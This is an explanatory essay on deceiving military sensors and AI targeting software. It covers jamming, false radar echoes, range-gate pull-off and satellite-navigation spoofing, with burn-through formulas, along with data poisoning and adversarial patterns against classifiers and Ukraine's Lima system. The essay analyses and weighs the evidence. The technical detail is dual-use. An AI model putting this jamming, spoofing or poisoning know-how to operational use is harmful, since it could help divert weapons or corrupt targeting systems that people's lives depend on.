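# Machine-versus-machine deception in war: jamming, spoofing, decoys and the burden on human commanders

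## How machines recognise military targets and what deceiving them means

Machine-versus-machine deception in war means giving false evidence to an enemy's automated sensors and software, so that they report weapons that are not there or miss real ones. It grew out of camouflage and electronic warfare, the contest over the electromagnetic spectrum, including radio and radar. For most of the twentieth century, deceivers had to fool a person watching a radar screen or studying an aerial photograph. Software now does much of the initial analysis, and the person often sees only a labelled symbol on a map. Deceivers also use machines, such as transmitters that forge radar echoes and, more recently, software that its developers hope will choose which echoes to forge without human help.

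Militaries already use some of this software in war. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) report that the US military uses a decision support system called Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. Defense One (2025) described a Chinese example, the arms maker Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, which Chinese observers say combines battlefield intelligence from several sources.

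### From sensor to attack

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood while a surveillance aircraft passes with its radar on. The radar sends out pulses and records the echoes as numbers for strength, direction and time of arrival. Metal reflects strongly, so the launcher leaves a bright patch in the data. Detection software compares each patch with its surroundings and keeps those that stand out by more than a set threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude rocks and farm machinery may also exclude a launcher under netting.

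Tracking software then combines detections from successive passes into a history of one object, which is important for targets that drive away after firing. Automatic target recognition software assigns the object to a class, such as truck, launcher or aircraft, based on its signature, meaning the radar, heat, visual, acoustic or radio traits by which a sensor recognises it. Ranking software then ranks the launcher against other targets by its value, the threat it poses, how soon it may move and which weapons can reach it. A person approves or refuses the strike. If they approve it, a gun, aircraft or missile attacks, and a drone may return later to assess the damage.

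Most real chains use more than one sensor, and combining the sensors' reports into one judgement about an object is called sensor fusion. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Dolan (2025) describes the sequence he finds in Russian and Chinese doctrine for attacking a command post. Mobile receivers locate the post by its radio emissions, a drone confirms the target, and massed artillery fires before the commander can react. Dolan trains intelligence staff at the US Army's National Training Center, where the resident opposing force rehearses the same sequence against visiting brigades, keeping its drones over a suspected position only long enough to confirm it.

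A false input can enter at nearly all of these steps. A transmitter can mask the launcher's echo or add a false one. A series of forged echoes can produce a false track. The classifier may label a dummy as a launcher if it has the right shape and heat. Ranking software usually works from the label and position supplied by earlier software, so it will rank a false launcher as high as a real one. The person at the end may catch the error, or may accept the label because a machine produced it (automation bias). The damage check may count a burnt dummy as a destroyed launcher.

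Jacob Simpson, in *Operations in deception* (2020), an article for the Australian defence site The Forge, described a more automated chain that several powers hope to build. One learned model analyses each type of data (image, text, signal), another fuses the results, and further models predict the enemy's next move and recommend a response. He concluded that an inaccuracy in one phase carries into every later phase. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a second sensor that works on a different principle can catch the first one's mistake, which is why the drone flies out to check the radio bearing. But the rule holds wherever a later step takes the earlier output as given, and a careful deceiver can prepare for the second sensor. Dolan advises American battalions to give a false command post working radios for the receivers to find, and then tents, antennas and a warm generator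 exhaust for the drone. He also expects that if defenders shoot down the drone, the enemy may take this as a sign that the target is real and fire without confirmation.

Errors of this kind can affect military operations even when no enemy has caused them. Bresnick and Probasco report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, using signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. They cite the case as an example of what can go wrong when a system combines different kinds of sources. An opponent who managed to plant misleading data in those sources could cause the same kind of error.

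### Stored signatures and trained classifiers

The older way to classify an object is to compare its signature with a library of signatures measured from known equipment. A particular radar, for instance, has a typical frequency, pulse length and interval between pulses. When a new signal arrives, software measures the same quantities and calculates how much they differ from each stored signature. It reports the closest match if the difference is below a set tolerance, and otherwise reports "unknown".

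Library matching is easy to inspect, and its weaknesses are clear. If a deceiver knows which quantities the software compares and can reproduce them, the software reports a match. A deceiver can also reserve some radar settings for wartime, which the software will label "unknown" at least until the other side updates its library.

A trained classifier learns from many labelled examples instead of storing such a list. The training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. Given a new image, it produces a score for each class, and most designs scale these scores so that they add up to one. In an invented example, an image might score 0.91 for launcher, 0.07 for truck and 0.02 for bus. A classifier tolerates more variety than a library, since a launcher covered in mud and seen from an odd angle may match no stored entry and still resemble the training examples.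 One disadvantage is that the scores cover only the classes that the developers chose. Unless they added a class for dummies, or a rule for rejecting strange inputs, the classifier has to label an inflatable launcher as one of the three. An object can also be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and still receive a high score. And because nobody can easily tell which traits drive the result, an opponent may find an adversarial pattern, a marking computed to make a particular kind of classifier err, that a human observer would ignore.

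Simpson draws a similar contrast between hand-written rules, such as those that designers gave the chess computer Deep Blue with chess masters' help, and rules that a program derives from data. He argues that because no data exist from wars that have not happened, developers will have to simulate much of what their systems learn from, and will base the simulation on their own side's beliefs about the enemy. An enemy who shapes those beliefs in peacetime therefore corrupts the training data without breaking into any computer. (Planting false training examples is usually called data poisoning, and Simpson considers the cyberattack version as well.) He also discusses software that watches for unusual activity. If it treats a sudden rise in Australian transport flights as a sign of coming attack, and the Australians know the threshold, they can stay just under it. If it keeps learning from live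 data, they can increase the flights gradually until a high number looks normal. Simpson proposes these methods but reports no trial of them.

### Jamming, spoofing, decoys and two types of deception

Jamming, spoofing and decoys make up most of what an opponent can use against the launcher's pursuers. Jamming sends energy into a receiver so that it cannot pick out the signal it needs. Spoofing sends a forged signal that a receiver accepts as real. A decoy is a physical object built so that the enemy mistakes it for a more valuable one. Spoofing and decoys both aim to create a false target, which is an entry in the sensor's output that corresponds to no real object of the reported kind. An inflatable launcher is a real object and returns real echoes, but it is a false target if the sensor's output labels it a launcher. Plain jamming more often leaves a gap in the picture. Operators can usually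 tell that something is interfering, though they may not know what the gap hides.

A classifier has no beliefs, so "deceiving" it is shorthand for making it produce a wrong output on which other software or people will act. The deception is still ultimately aimed at people. The classic treatment of the subject, *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), defines deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". The definition comes from an essay by Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, which they republished in a 1982 book. They say a deceiver has three successive goals, which are to condition the target's beliefs, to influence his actions, and to benefit from those actions. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has reached only the first goal, and this applies with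 some force to research on classifiers. A wrong label in a test reaches the first goal at best, whereas a deception reaches the third if, for example, the enemy fires a missile at a dummy while the real launcher escapes.

Daniel and colleagues also distinguish two types of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. Their example is Plan Bodyguard of 1944, in which the Allies threatened invasions at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean and helped to keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. Before the German attack of June 1941, Stalin believed the build-up on his border was part of an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain, and he expected an ultimatum before any war. The two types are ends of a scale,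 and most cases fall between them because prudent commanders seldom commit fully to one interpretation. A plan to mislead often ends up only confusing the target. US Army doctrine has kept the distinction, and a manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lists delay and "operational paralysis" among the expected effects of ambiguity-increasing deception.

When a machine identifies targets for a commander, one trick can misdirect the machine and leave the commander uncertain at the same time. Suppose the owner of the launcher puts nine good dummies around it. The classifier may label all ten objects "launcher" with high scores, and so be wrong about nine of them. The commander knows that the enemy uses dummies, so for him the output is an ambiguous target set, a list on which he cannot reliably tell the real targets from the false. He may fire at all ten, wait for better information,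 or pick one. The high scores do little to help him choose, because all ten objects have them.

*Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) cites Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles between 1914 and 1969. Attackers who used neither deception nor surprise inflicted casualties at a ratio of 1.1 to 1. The ratio was 1.3 with deception alone, 2.0 with surprise alone and 6.3 with both. Deception apparently helps mainly by producing surprise. However, these are correlations from battles in which people were the ones deceived, and nobody knows whether the figures carry over to cases where software does the first sorting.

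### How much the machines do

Talk of AI deceiving AI tends to run together three situations that are quite different in practice.

A passive object, such as a net, a painted panel or a dummy, may fool the other side's classifier even though the deceiver uses no active machine. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Engineer Research and Development Center, Yu and Chopra altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of two American army vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier, and a neural network trained to recognise them did worse. Because they used small models and a smartphone camera, the experiment demonstrates a weakness but tells us very little about a full-sized Bradley at long range in bad weather. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations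 had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the system's inner workings. On the battlefield, Ukraine confused Russian forces with rudimentary decoys in 2022 and has since moved to decoys that work in several parts of the spectrum, according to Posey and Zesinger, but they do not separate errors by software from errors by Russian soldiers.

A programmed device may imitate a signature by sending out what its builders set it to send, without having to learn anything. This is the active kind of deception with the longest combat record. In Operation Bolo, in 1967, American F-4 fighters copied the radio chatter of the less agile F-105 bombers and carried the F-105s' usual electronic pods. North Vietnamese MiG-21s came up expecting easy targets and, by Posey and Zesinger's count, lost seven aircraft while the Americans lost none. The operation deceived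 people reading their instruments. Digital radio frequency memory, a modern equivalent, records a radar pulse and replays an altered copy.

In the third situation, one learning system adapts to another. This is part of cognitive electronic warfare, in which software senses, chooses and adapts its actions during the engagement. The public evidence for it is much thinner. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes work at a Chinese military-linked university, where engineers trained defending drones to pick off the most vulnerable attacker, as hawks do, and trained attacking drones to dodge like doves. In a simulated five-on-five fight, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. Both sides had learned, but they competed only in manoeuvre and forged no signatures, and nothing in the account indicates that either side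 kept learning during the fight. A January 2026 article in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, summarised by Chinascope, claims that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from experimental theory to active deployment, but the summary cites no engagement to support this.

### China's published scheme, and the distance to ability

Chinese military writers have been more open than most about how they would attack an enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises a proposal in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to divide the enemy's system into data, algorithms and computing power and attack all three at once. The source is very probably a 20 May 2025 article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) lists as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare".

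Attacks on data use junk inputs, corrupted examples, and coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another type, and even its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks, for instance to disturb the reward signals that guide a system so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. The scheme divides attacks on computing power into "hard-kill" attacks, which are physical and cyber strikes on data centres and links, and "soft-kill" attacks, which flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to overload scarce processors. In the launcher example, the Chinese planner would disguise a lorry as the launcher, exploit the classifier's blind spots, and give the enemy's computers more signals than they can sort in time.

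The idea also has a defensive origin. Five years earlier, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data, and that each side in a war should expect the other to break into its systems. The writer was listing the risks of military AI in general, including China's own.

Units have begun to train along these lines. Defense One recounts a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue Force appeared to wipe out the Red Force's artillery. The Red commander had spread decoy guns and imitation unit signatures over the range. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out the decoys, Blue's guns revealed their positions by firing, and Blue lost more than half of its fire units. The account comes from the winning commander and omits how many decoys the software mislabelled and how many a human operator had approved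 as targets. Chinese firms also advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and equipment that generates false target signals, but the advertising does not show how well these products work against a foreign army's classifiers.

Several observers doubt that the PLA can yet do what its writers describe. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) found that Chinese authors were still debating how AI would change war. Morris and colleagues note that PLA writers frankly admit to incompatible hardware and software, data held in separate systems, and commanders who either have more information than they can handle or rely too much on automation. In Military Times's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University said that the PLA lacks the operational data that American forces have gathered over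 decades. A force needs such data both to train its own classifiers and to learn what would fool someone else's. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of PLA procurement requests found tests of AI for target acquisition on land, at sea and in space, but such requests don't show that the systems work under attack.

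An article published by Taiwan's navy, *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* ("On changes in Chinese Communist wargaming"), also recommends data poisoning and tactical deception against the PLA's own AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should poison adversaries' training data through covert action. Neither is evidence that anyone has yet poisoned the training data of a working military system.

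## Jamming, false radar echoes and forged navigation signals

Unlike data poisoning, radio interference has been used in combat for more than a century. It acts before a classifier does, by changing what a sensor measures or the position that a weapon's navigation receiver calculates.

### Why jamming works best at long range

A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that falls on each square metre drops with the square of the distance. The target scatters a small part of that power back, and the echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The two losses multiply, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and has one-sixteenth of the strength at twice the distance. A signal from a jammer on the target makes only the return trip, so it weakens with the square of the distance and keeps a quarter of its strength at twice the distance. The jammer therefore has the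 advantage at long range and loses it as the target approaches the radar.

To find where the advantage changes hands, suppose that the radar transmits power $P_t$ through an antenna with gain $G_t$, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in one direction. The target is at distance $R$ and has a radar cross-section $\sigma$, roughly its effective reflecting area. If the radar's antenna collects power over an area $A$, the echo arrives with strength

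$$S = \frac{P_t G_t \, \sigma A}{(4\pi R^2)^2}$$

and a jammer with effective power $P_j$ (transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain) arrives with strength

$$J = \frac{P_j A}{4\pi R^2}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the ratio of jamming to signal, as in USAFA's *Demo — Jammer / J/S Explorer*, from a US Air Force Academy course:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi P_j R^2}{P_t G_t \, \sigma}.$$

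The radar has one more advantage. It stores the exact shape of the pulse it sent, and by adding up whatever matches that shape it strengthens the echo relative to random noise. Engineers call the improvement processing gain, $G_p$. The burn-through range is the distance at which the echo overcomes the jamming, and the textbook derivation, for instance in radartutorial.eu's *Radar Basics*, sets the ratio to 1 and solves for distance. With processing gain included, this gives

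$$R_b = \sqrt{\frac{P_t G_t \, \sigma \, G_p}{4\pi P_j}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a radar has a power of 100 kW, an antenna gain of 1,000 and a processing gain of 1,000. Its target has a cross-section of 5 square metres and carries a jammer with 100 W of effective power, all within the band that the radar receives. The processed echo and the jamming are equally strong at about 20 km, which is the burn-through range. At 40 km the jamming is four times as strong as the echo, and at 10 km the echo is four times as strong as the jamming. Raising the jammer's power to 400 W halves the burn-through range to 10 km. With the original 100 W jammer, a stealthier target with a tenth of the cross-section would reduce the range to a little over 6 km.

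The burn-through range is quite sensitive to the processing gain. USAFA's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* estimates that a modern tracking radar can tolerate jamming roughly ten times as strong as the echo. Substituting ten for the thousand in the example shortens the range from 20 km to 2 km. The formula also leaves out losses, weather and the radar's own noise, so it is better for showing which factors affect the range than for predicting how a particular radar would perform.

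The main countermeasure is to change frequency. A jammer that concentrates its power on one narrow band becomes ineffective when the radar moves to another. The jammer can cover every frequency the radar might use, but this spreads its power more thinly. Over ten times the bandwidth, only a tenth of the power reaches the receiver's band, and the burn-through range in the example grows from 20 km to about 63 km (if the radar could detect the target that far away without jamming). However, a radar can only use the frequencies its hardware allows, and a jammer can sweep a concentrated signal across them. Some newer jammers are designed to adapt to the radar's changes during the engagement.

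A separate aircraft can also carry the jammer and stay out of danger. The jamming signal stays at a constant strength, while the echo from the approaching attackers grows sixteenfold each time they halve their distance to the radar. The signal also usually has to enter the radar's antenna from the side, where the antenna is much less sensitive, so the jammer needs much more power.

When jamming succeeds, an operator at a traditional display sees a bright streak of noise in the jammer's direction. An automated radar may show less, because designers commonly make its detection threshold rise with the surrounding noise to prevent thousands of false detections. Real targets in that direction then disappear from the output, and the tracking software extends their old tracks from the last known speed. Jamming also puts the jammer at risk, because some missiles can steer towards the source.

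### False echoes from a recorded pulse

Early deception jammers received a radar pulse and sent back a reply after a fixed delay. The reply made the target appear farther away, but it did not preserve the exact phase and frequency of the original, so a reasonably good radar could reject it. Digital radio frequency memory largely solved this problem. USAFA's *Reading — Active Deception* explains that it works from digital samples of the pulse and can therefore reproduce the original almost perfectly.

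A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If the jammer adds a delay $\Delta t$, the apparent distance increases by

$$\Delta R = \frac{c \, \Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the radar's software assumes that the pulse travelled out and back. In 10 microseconds light travels 3 km, so a copy delayed by 10 microseconds appears 1.5 km farther away than the aircraft that sent it. A small shift in frequency gives the copy a false speed, and its strength gives it a false size. Several copies with different delays look like several objects.

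A faithful copy of the radar's pulse needs very little power. In the worked example, 100 W of noise only just matched the echo at 20 km, because the radar's processing strengthened the echo a thousandfold relative to the noise. A copy with the same shape as the pulse gets the same gain, so a tenth of a watt of effective power would match the echo. Even less may be enough, since Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), of Northeastern University, point out that a false target needs only to exceed the radar's detection threshold. EMSOPEDIA's *Signal-Data Processing Deception* gives a higher standard, with the false echo at least as strong as the real one and preferably stronger. The standards probably differ because they apply to different purposes. A weak copy can add a false target to a search radar's list, but a jammer has to outdo the real echo to take over an existing track.

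When false echoes succeed, the software reports them as ordinary detections. It may open a track for each one, so the operator may see a dozen aircraft symbols where there is one aircraft. The screen may show no sign of interference, which is why the academy's course notes describe tracking a false return as in some ways worse than being blinded by noise.

The main countermeasure is to vary the pulse, so that a copy of the last one doesn't match the next. This works best against false echoes that appear nearer than the aircraft. To create one, the jammer must transmit before the real pulse reaches it, so it has to predict the pulse. EMSOPEDIA describes how a jammer can do this by analysing the intervals between earlier pulses. Irregular intervals and changing pulse shapes spoil the prediction, but the jammer can still copy the current pulse and return it slightly late, so false echoes beyond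 the aircraft are harder to eliminate.

Software can also look for inconsistencies. A false aircraft's frequency shift may imply one speed while its distance changes at another, or its signal may carry small timing errors from the copying process. Echoes from a single jammer also tend to line up in one direction, and a second radar elsewhere may not confirm them, which is one reason for sensor fusion. But a careful deceiver can make speed and distance agree, and these checks take time when a missile is on its way and the deceiver may need only a few seconds.

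### Drawing a tracker off its target

Extra echoes alone do not break a radar's existing track. A tracking radar predicts how far away its target should be at the next pulse, examines a narrow window around that distance, and then centres the window on the strongest return. Engineers call this window a range gate, and the standard technique for drawing it away from the target is range-gate pull-off.

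The jammer first returns a copy that coincides with the real echo but is stronger. The tracker does not separate them, and its window settles on the copy. The jammer then gradually increases the delay, and the window follows the copy away from the aircraft. At a delay of 10 microseconds, the window is 1.5 km beyond the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the window is empty. A jammer can similarly shift the copy's frequency to draw the tracker away from the aircraft's true speed, and it can combine the two methods so that the false range and speed are consistent.

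During most of this process, the track looks healthy both in the software and to the operator. Its speed changes a little, perhaps as an aircraft's would in a turn. When the jammer stops, the aircraft is no longer in the radar's window. The tracker continues along the predicted path for a while, then drops the track or searches again.

Leading-edge tracking is the usual defense against delayed false echoes. The real echo arrives before any delayed copy, so the radar follows the front of the return instead of its strongest part. This depends on the copy arriving late, but a jammer that can predict the next pulse can send its copy early. Noise over the first part of the echo could also make the front hard to find. However, the jammer's copy has to be stronger than the real echo, and the echo catches up in strength as the aircraft gets closer, for the same reason that it overcomes noise jamming.

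According to the academy's notes, deception mostly gains time and creates doubt, and rarely ends a track permanently. The notes cover principles and do not report combat trials. Armed forces seldom publish how radar deception performed in battle, partly because the results would help the other side correct its radars. Much more is public about satellite navigation, because interference also affects civilian phones and ships, and sometimes sites in neighbouring countries, such as a fuel depot.

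### Jamming and forging satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive extremely weak, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. The receiver then usually reports that it has no position, and a well-designed weapon switches to inertial navigation, estimating its position from its own measured acceleration and turns. Small errors accumulate as it flies. Infostart's *Az egész világ irigykedhet Ukrajna filléres „vaskupolájára”* (2026), a Hungarian report based on one in the Kyiv Post, puts the error at up to 2,000 metres for every 100 km flown. At that rate, a missile that lost the satellite signals 50 km from its target could miss by a kilometre.

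Spoofing gives a receiver a false position instead of depriving it of one. According to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN's summary of a Telegraph report, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, said that open civilian signals are unencrypted, so software to forge them plausibly is easy to write. An attacker may first jam the receiver to make it search for a signal, then send a stronger forged one. Faragher also said that forged dates, wrong by years or decades, can make a drone's computer freeze or restart. After a successful spoof, the receiver reports a false position with no sign of trouble, and the guidance software uses it to correct the weapon's course towards the target. If the weapon has no live link to an operator, its owners may learn of the error only from where it lands.

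Encryption helps against forgery because the attacker can't produce valid new signals, but it doesn't stop jamming. A receiver can also compare the position it gets from satellites with its inertial estimate and reject a sudden jump. This works less well against an error that grows slowly, because inertial navigation also drifts.

The Iran war produced unusually broad evidence of interference, though it came from firms that were not fighting in the war. Within 24 hours of the first US-Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, ships in nearby waters appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected ships that day, according to the CNN report *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels by 3 March.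 The two firms evidently count differently.

Combatants use this interference against drones and missiles, but it also affected the ships because they were within range. Ships broadcast their satellite-derived positions to avoid collisions, so a ship with a deceived receiver appears in the wrong place on everyone else's map as well as its own. The counts establish that interference was widespread, but not how many weapons it diverted.

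### Ukraine's Lima system

The most prominent claims about diverted weapons concern Lima, a network of transmitters that the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems developed with Night Watch, a military electronic warfare unit. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the developers started with jamming and later added false coordinates. Phones around Kyiv then began to show their location as Lima, Peru. An upgraded version, Lima Quant, arrived in Kyiv in August 2025.

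The unit's commander, who uses the call sign Alchemist, says in Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* that the system can also shift a missile's coordinates by several kilometres, so that it falls in a field. This smaller error is probably the better deception because it is more believable. A missile whose software checks for sudden jumps could easily reject a position in South America, leaving it in much the same condition as if it had been jammed.

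Russia's main countermeasure is an antenna with several elements. Software compares the signals arriving at each element to find the direction of the interference, then combines them so that the interference largely cancels out. As a rule, an antenna can cancel fewer sources than it has elements, so a defender can try to overwhelm it with more transmitters. In *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Night Watch officers recount finding Chinese-made antennas of this type in Russian weapons at the end of 2024 and working with Cascade for three months on an answer. The Russians then increased the number of elements from four to eight, 16 and 32, each time in reaction to a new version of Lima.

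Alchemist claims Lima now prevents the antenna from recognising where the false signals come from. He told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*) that 32 stations are enough to cut off a Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile, from its satellites. He also says a third type of signal makes the receiver load incorrect satellite data, which stays wrong long after the missile has left the area. Nobody outside the programme has publicly confirmed this mechanism.

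Alchemist told the Kyiv Independent in April 2026 that only one of 59 Kinzhals had got through, and Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, confirmed the figure. Cascade said its 58 successes began the previous summer. Those missiles would be a large share of all the Kinzhals used in the war, since Ukraine's Air Force had counted 86 launches in the four years to February 2026.

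Alchemist later gave the New York Times a different figure, saying that 33 of 62 Kinzhals entering Lima Quant's coverage had broken apart in flight and the rest had missed. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*, the newspaper could not confirm this or Cascade's claim that more than 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles were diverted in the first three months of 2026. Air Force reports from the period mentioned missiles that failed to reach their targets, but the failures alone don't show what caused them. Ukraine won't disclose how many losses it attributes to electronic warfare and how many to faults in flight, and the Wall Street Journal reports that the two can be hard to tell apart.

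A better test would compare how far missiles miss with Lima on and off. Alchemist offers a rough version of this for the Iskander, a ballistic missile related to the Kinzhal. He says it used to land within about 10 metres of its target but has recently missed by 100 metres to over a kilometre. If his figures are accurate, they are stronger evidence than a count of failures, because a random fault is unlikely to degrade a whole series of strikes. But he gave no data that others could check. Several Ukrainian and Western air-defence specialists told the Wall Street Journal that such a system can defeat ballistic missiles, though Russian ones still got through Kyiv's defences in 2026.

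The evidence is weaker still for the Oreshnik, a larger ballistic missile. Night Watch soldiers say they diverted two of them on 24 May 2026. They say one fell among garages near Bila Tserkva and the other broke up, scattering debris over occupied Donetsk. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian electronic warfare ship "Lima" deflected two "Oreshnik" missiles* also reports Vladimir Putin's claim that Russia struck where it was convenient to observe the results. Both sides have an interest in having their accounts believed.

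For the slower Shahed drones, there is at least an estimate from outside the company. HotNews.ro's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima*, a Romanian version of a report by the Spanish agency EFE, cites military experts who think electronic warfare diverted about 40 per cent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, said jammed Shaheds wander over the city and its surroundings looking for a signal rather than crashing, which gives air defences more time to shoot them down.

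In response, Russia first used radio links so that operators could steer the drones, until Ukraine began jamming the links. According to Beskrestnov, the drones now fly on from their last satellite position towards, for example, a point in the city centre. This inaccuracy matters much less to a force willing to hit any part of a city than to one aiming at a particular power station. Skoretsky, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, warned that weapons that lose the signal still fall and can do damage. Lima also sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

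### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station. Estonia's security service confirmed that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian, and Kyiv later confirmed the origin of others. Why they strayed is less certain. A Latvian military official thought that the drone in his country had probably veered off course or met electronic interference. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) left open whether Russia had redirected the drones or was only protecting its ports, and added that small navigation errors grow over flights of up to 1,000 km.

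On 7 May two more drones struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne in Latvia, damaging four empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister lost his post over the incident. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of a Russian tactic. But Ukraine had good reason to blame Russia, because Ukrainian drones had hit an ally.

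According to Faragher, the drones turn west because forged signals place them deeper inside Russia than they really are. Even if he is right, the Russians may not have intended to send them into Estonia, since a false position meant only to protect a port near St Petersburg could have the same effect. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, a Polish report, cites the Finnish armed forces' figure of about 2,500 Ukrainian drones sent towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week of March. The Times, as summarised by UNIAN, counted only about ten that interference may have sent into NATO airspace since that month. So few strays could easily be a side effect of Russian defences, although Russia might also have redirected a handful on purpose.

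Flight data from a recovered drone could help distinguish a forged position from slow inertial drift, because the two would leave different traces. The officials quoted in these reports cite no such data. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, told The Times that establishing responsibility can take several days, and he thinks this delay helps Russia cause friction between Ukraine and its allies. Governments have to respond much sooner. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported for Reuters in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that NATO scrambled jets and the three Baltic states briefly told people to take shelter when at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace overnight before 11 November.

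## Jammers and radars that learn from each other

Ukrainian engineers needed three months to adapt Lima to one new type of Russian antenna. Cognitive electronic warfare is an attempt to make such changes in software during the engagement, within seconds or less. Much of the public research is on radars and the jammers used against them.

### Why stored libraries fall behind

A conventional jammer uses a signature library in which engineers have paired each known radar with a jamming technique. This worked well while a radar's waveform (the frequency, length, shape and spacing of its pulses) depended mostly on its hardware, because an air force could record the signals in peacetime and expect to meet roughly the same ones in war.

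Software generates a modern radar's waveform, so the owners can load a new one overnight and the radar can vary it from pulse to pulse. The new signal may match nothing in the jammer's library, which leaves the jammer without a technique, or it may fall within the tolerance of the wrong entry, and the jammer applies a technique meant for a different radar. Widening the tolerance reduces the first error and increases the second. The full remedy is to record the signal, analyse it on the ground, devise a technique and distribute an updated library, by which time the waveform may have changed again.

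Karen Haigh, a consultant who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, argues in her lecture slides *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that traditional designs are failing. Engagements have become too fast and complex for them, she says, and they have no method for handling an unfamiliar transmitter. By her count, a single radio unit has more than 1,000 adjustable settings, so nobody could list a tested response for every combination.

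### The loop, and how a jammer judges its own effect

Haigh defines a cognitive system as one that predicts what will happen in the spectrum, makes decisions to reach a goal, and learns from its own actions, all fast enough for the mission and with little human supervision. When an aircraft's jammer meets an unfamiliar radar, it does this in a six-step loop.

The jammer first senses the radar's pulses, usually by pausing its own transmission, which would otherwise drown them out. It then classifies the signal. Even if it cannot identify the radar, it may be able to tell whether the radar is searching the sky or tracking one aircraft. It predicts which technique, such as noise or false echoes, will work best, and transmits it. It then assesses whether the technique had the intended effect and updates its predictions, so that it favours techniques that worked and drops the others.

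Judging the effect is the hardest of these steps, because the jammer can't see whether the radar still has a track and must infer it from the radar's later transmissions. If the radar returns from tracking to searching, the jamming may have broken its track, or the crew may have switched for another reason. Haigh's scheme compares the effects the software predicted with those it observed, which she calls electronic warfare battle damage assessment. She told the podcast summarised in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) that armed forces have historically lagged in checking whether intended effects are occurring.

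Some invented numbers show how misleading the evidence can be. Suppose that a technique breaks the radar's track half the time. A radar that has lost its track returns to searching in 80 per cent of cases, and one that still has its track does so in 30 per cent. If the jammer then detects a return to searching, the probability that it succeeded is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73.$$

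More than a quarter of the apparent successes are therefore false. A technique that never broke a track would still seem to work 30 per cent of the time. The radar's designers can make matters worse for the jammer by having the radar return to searching 80 per cent of the time even when it still has its track. The probability that the jamming worked then stays at 0.5 whether or not the radar switches, so the jammer learns nothing from the switch. This interrupts the radar's tracking, although a second radar could cover the gap.

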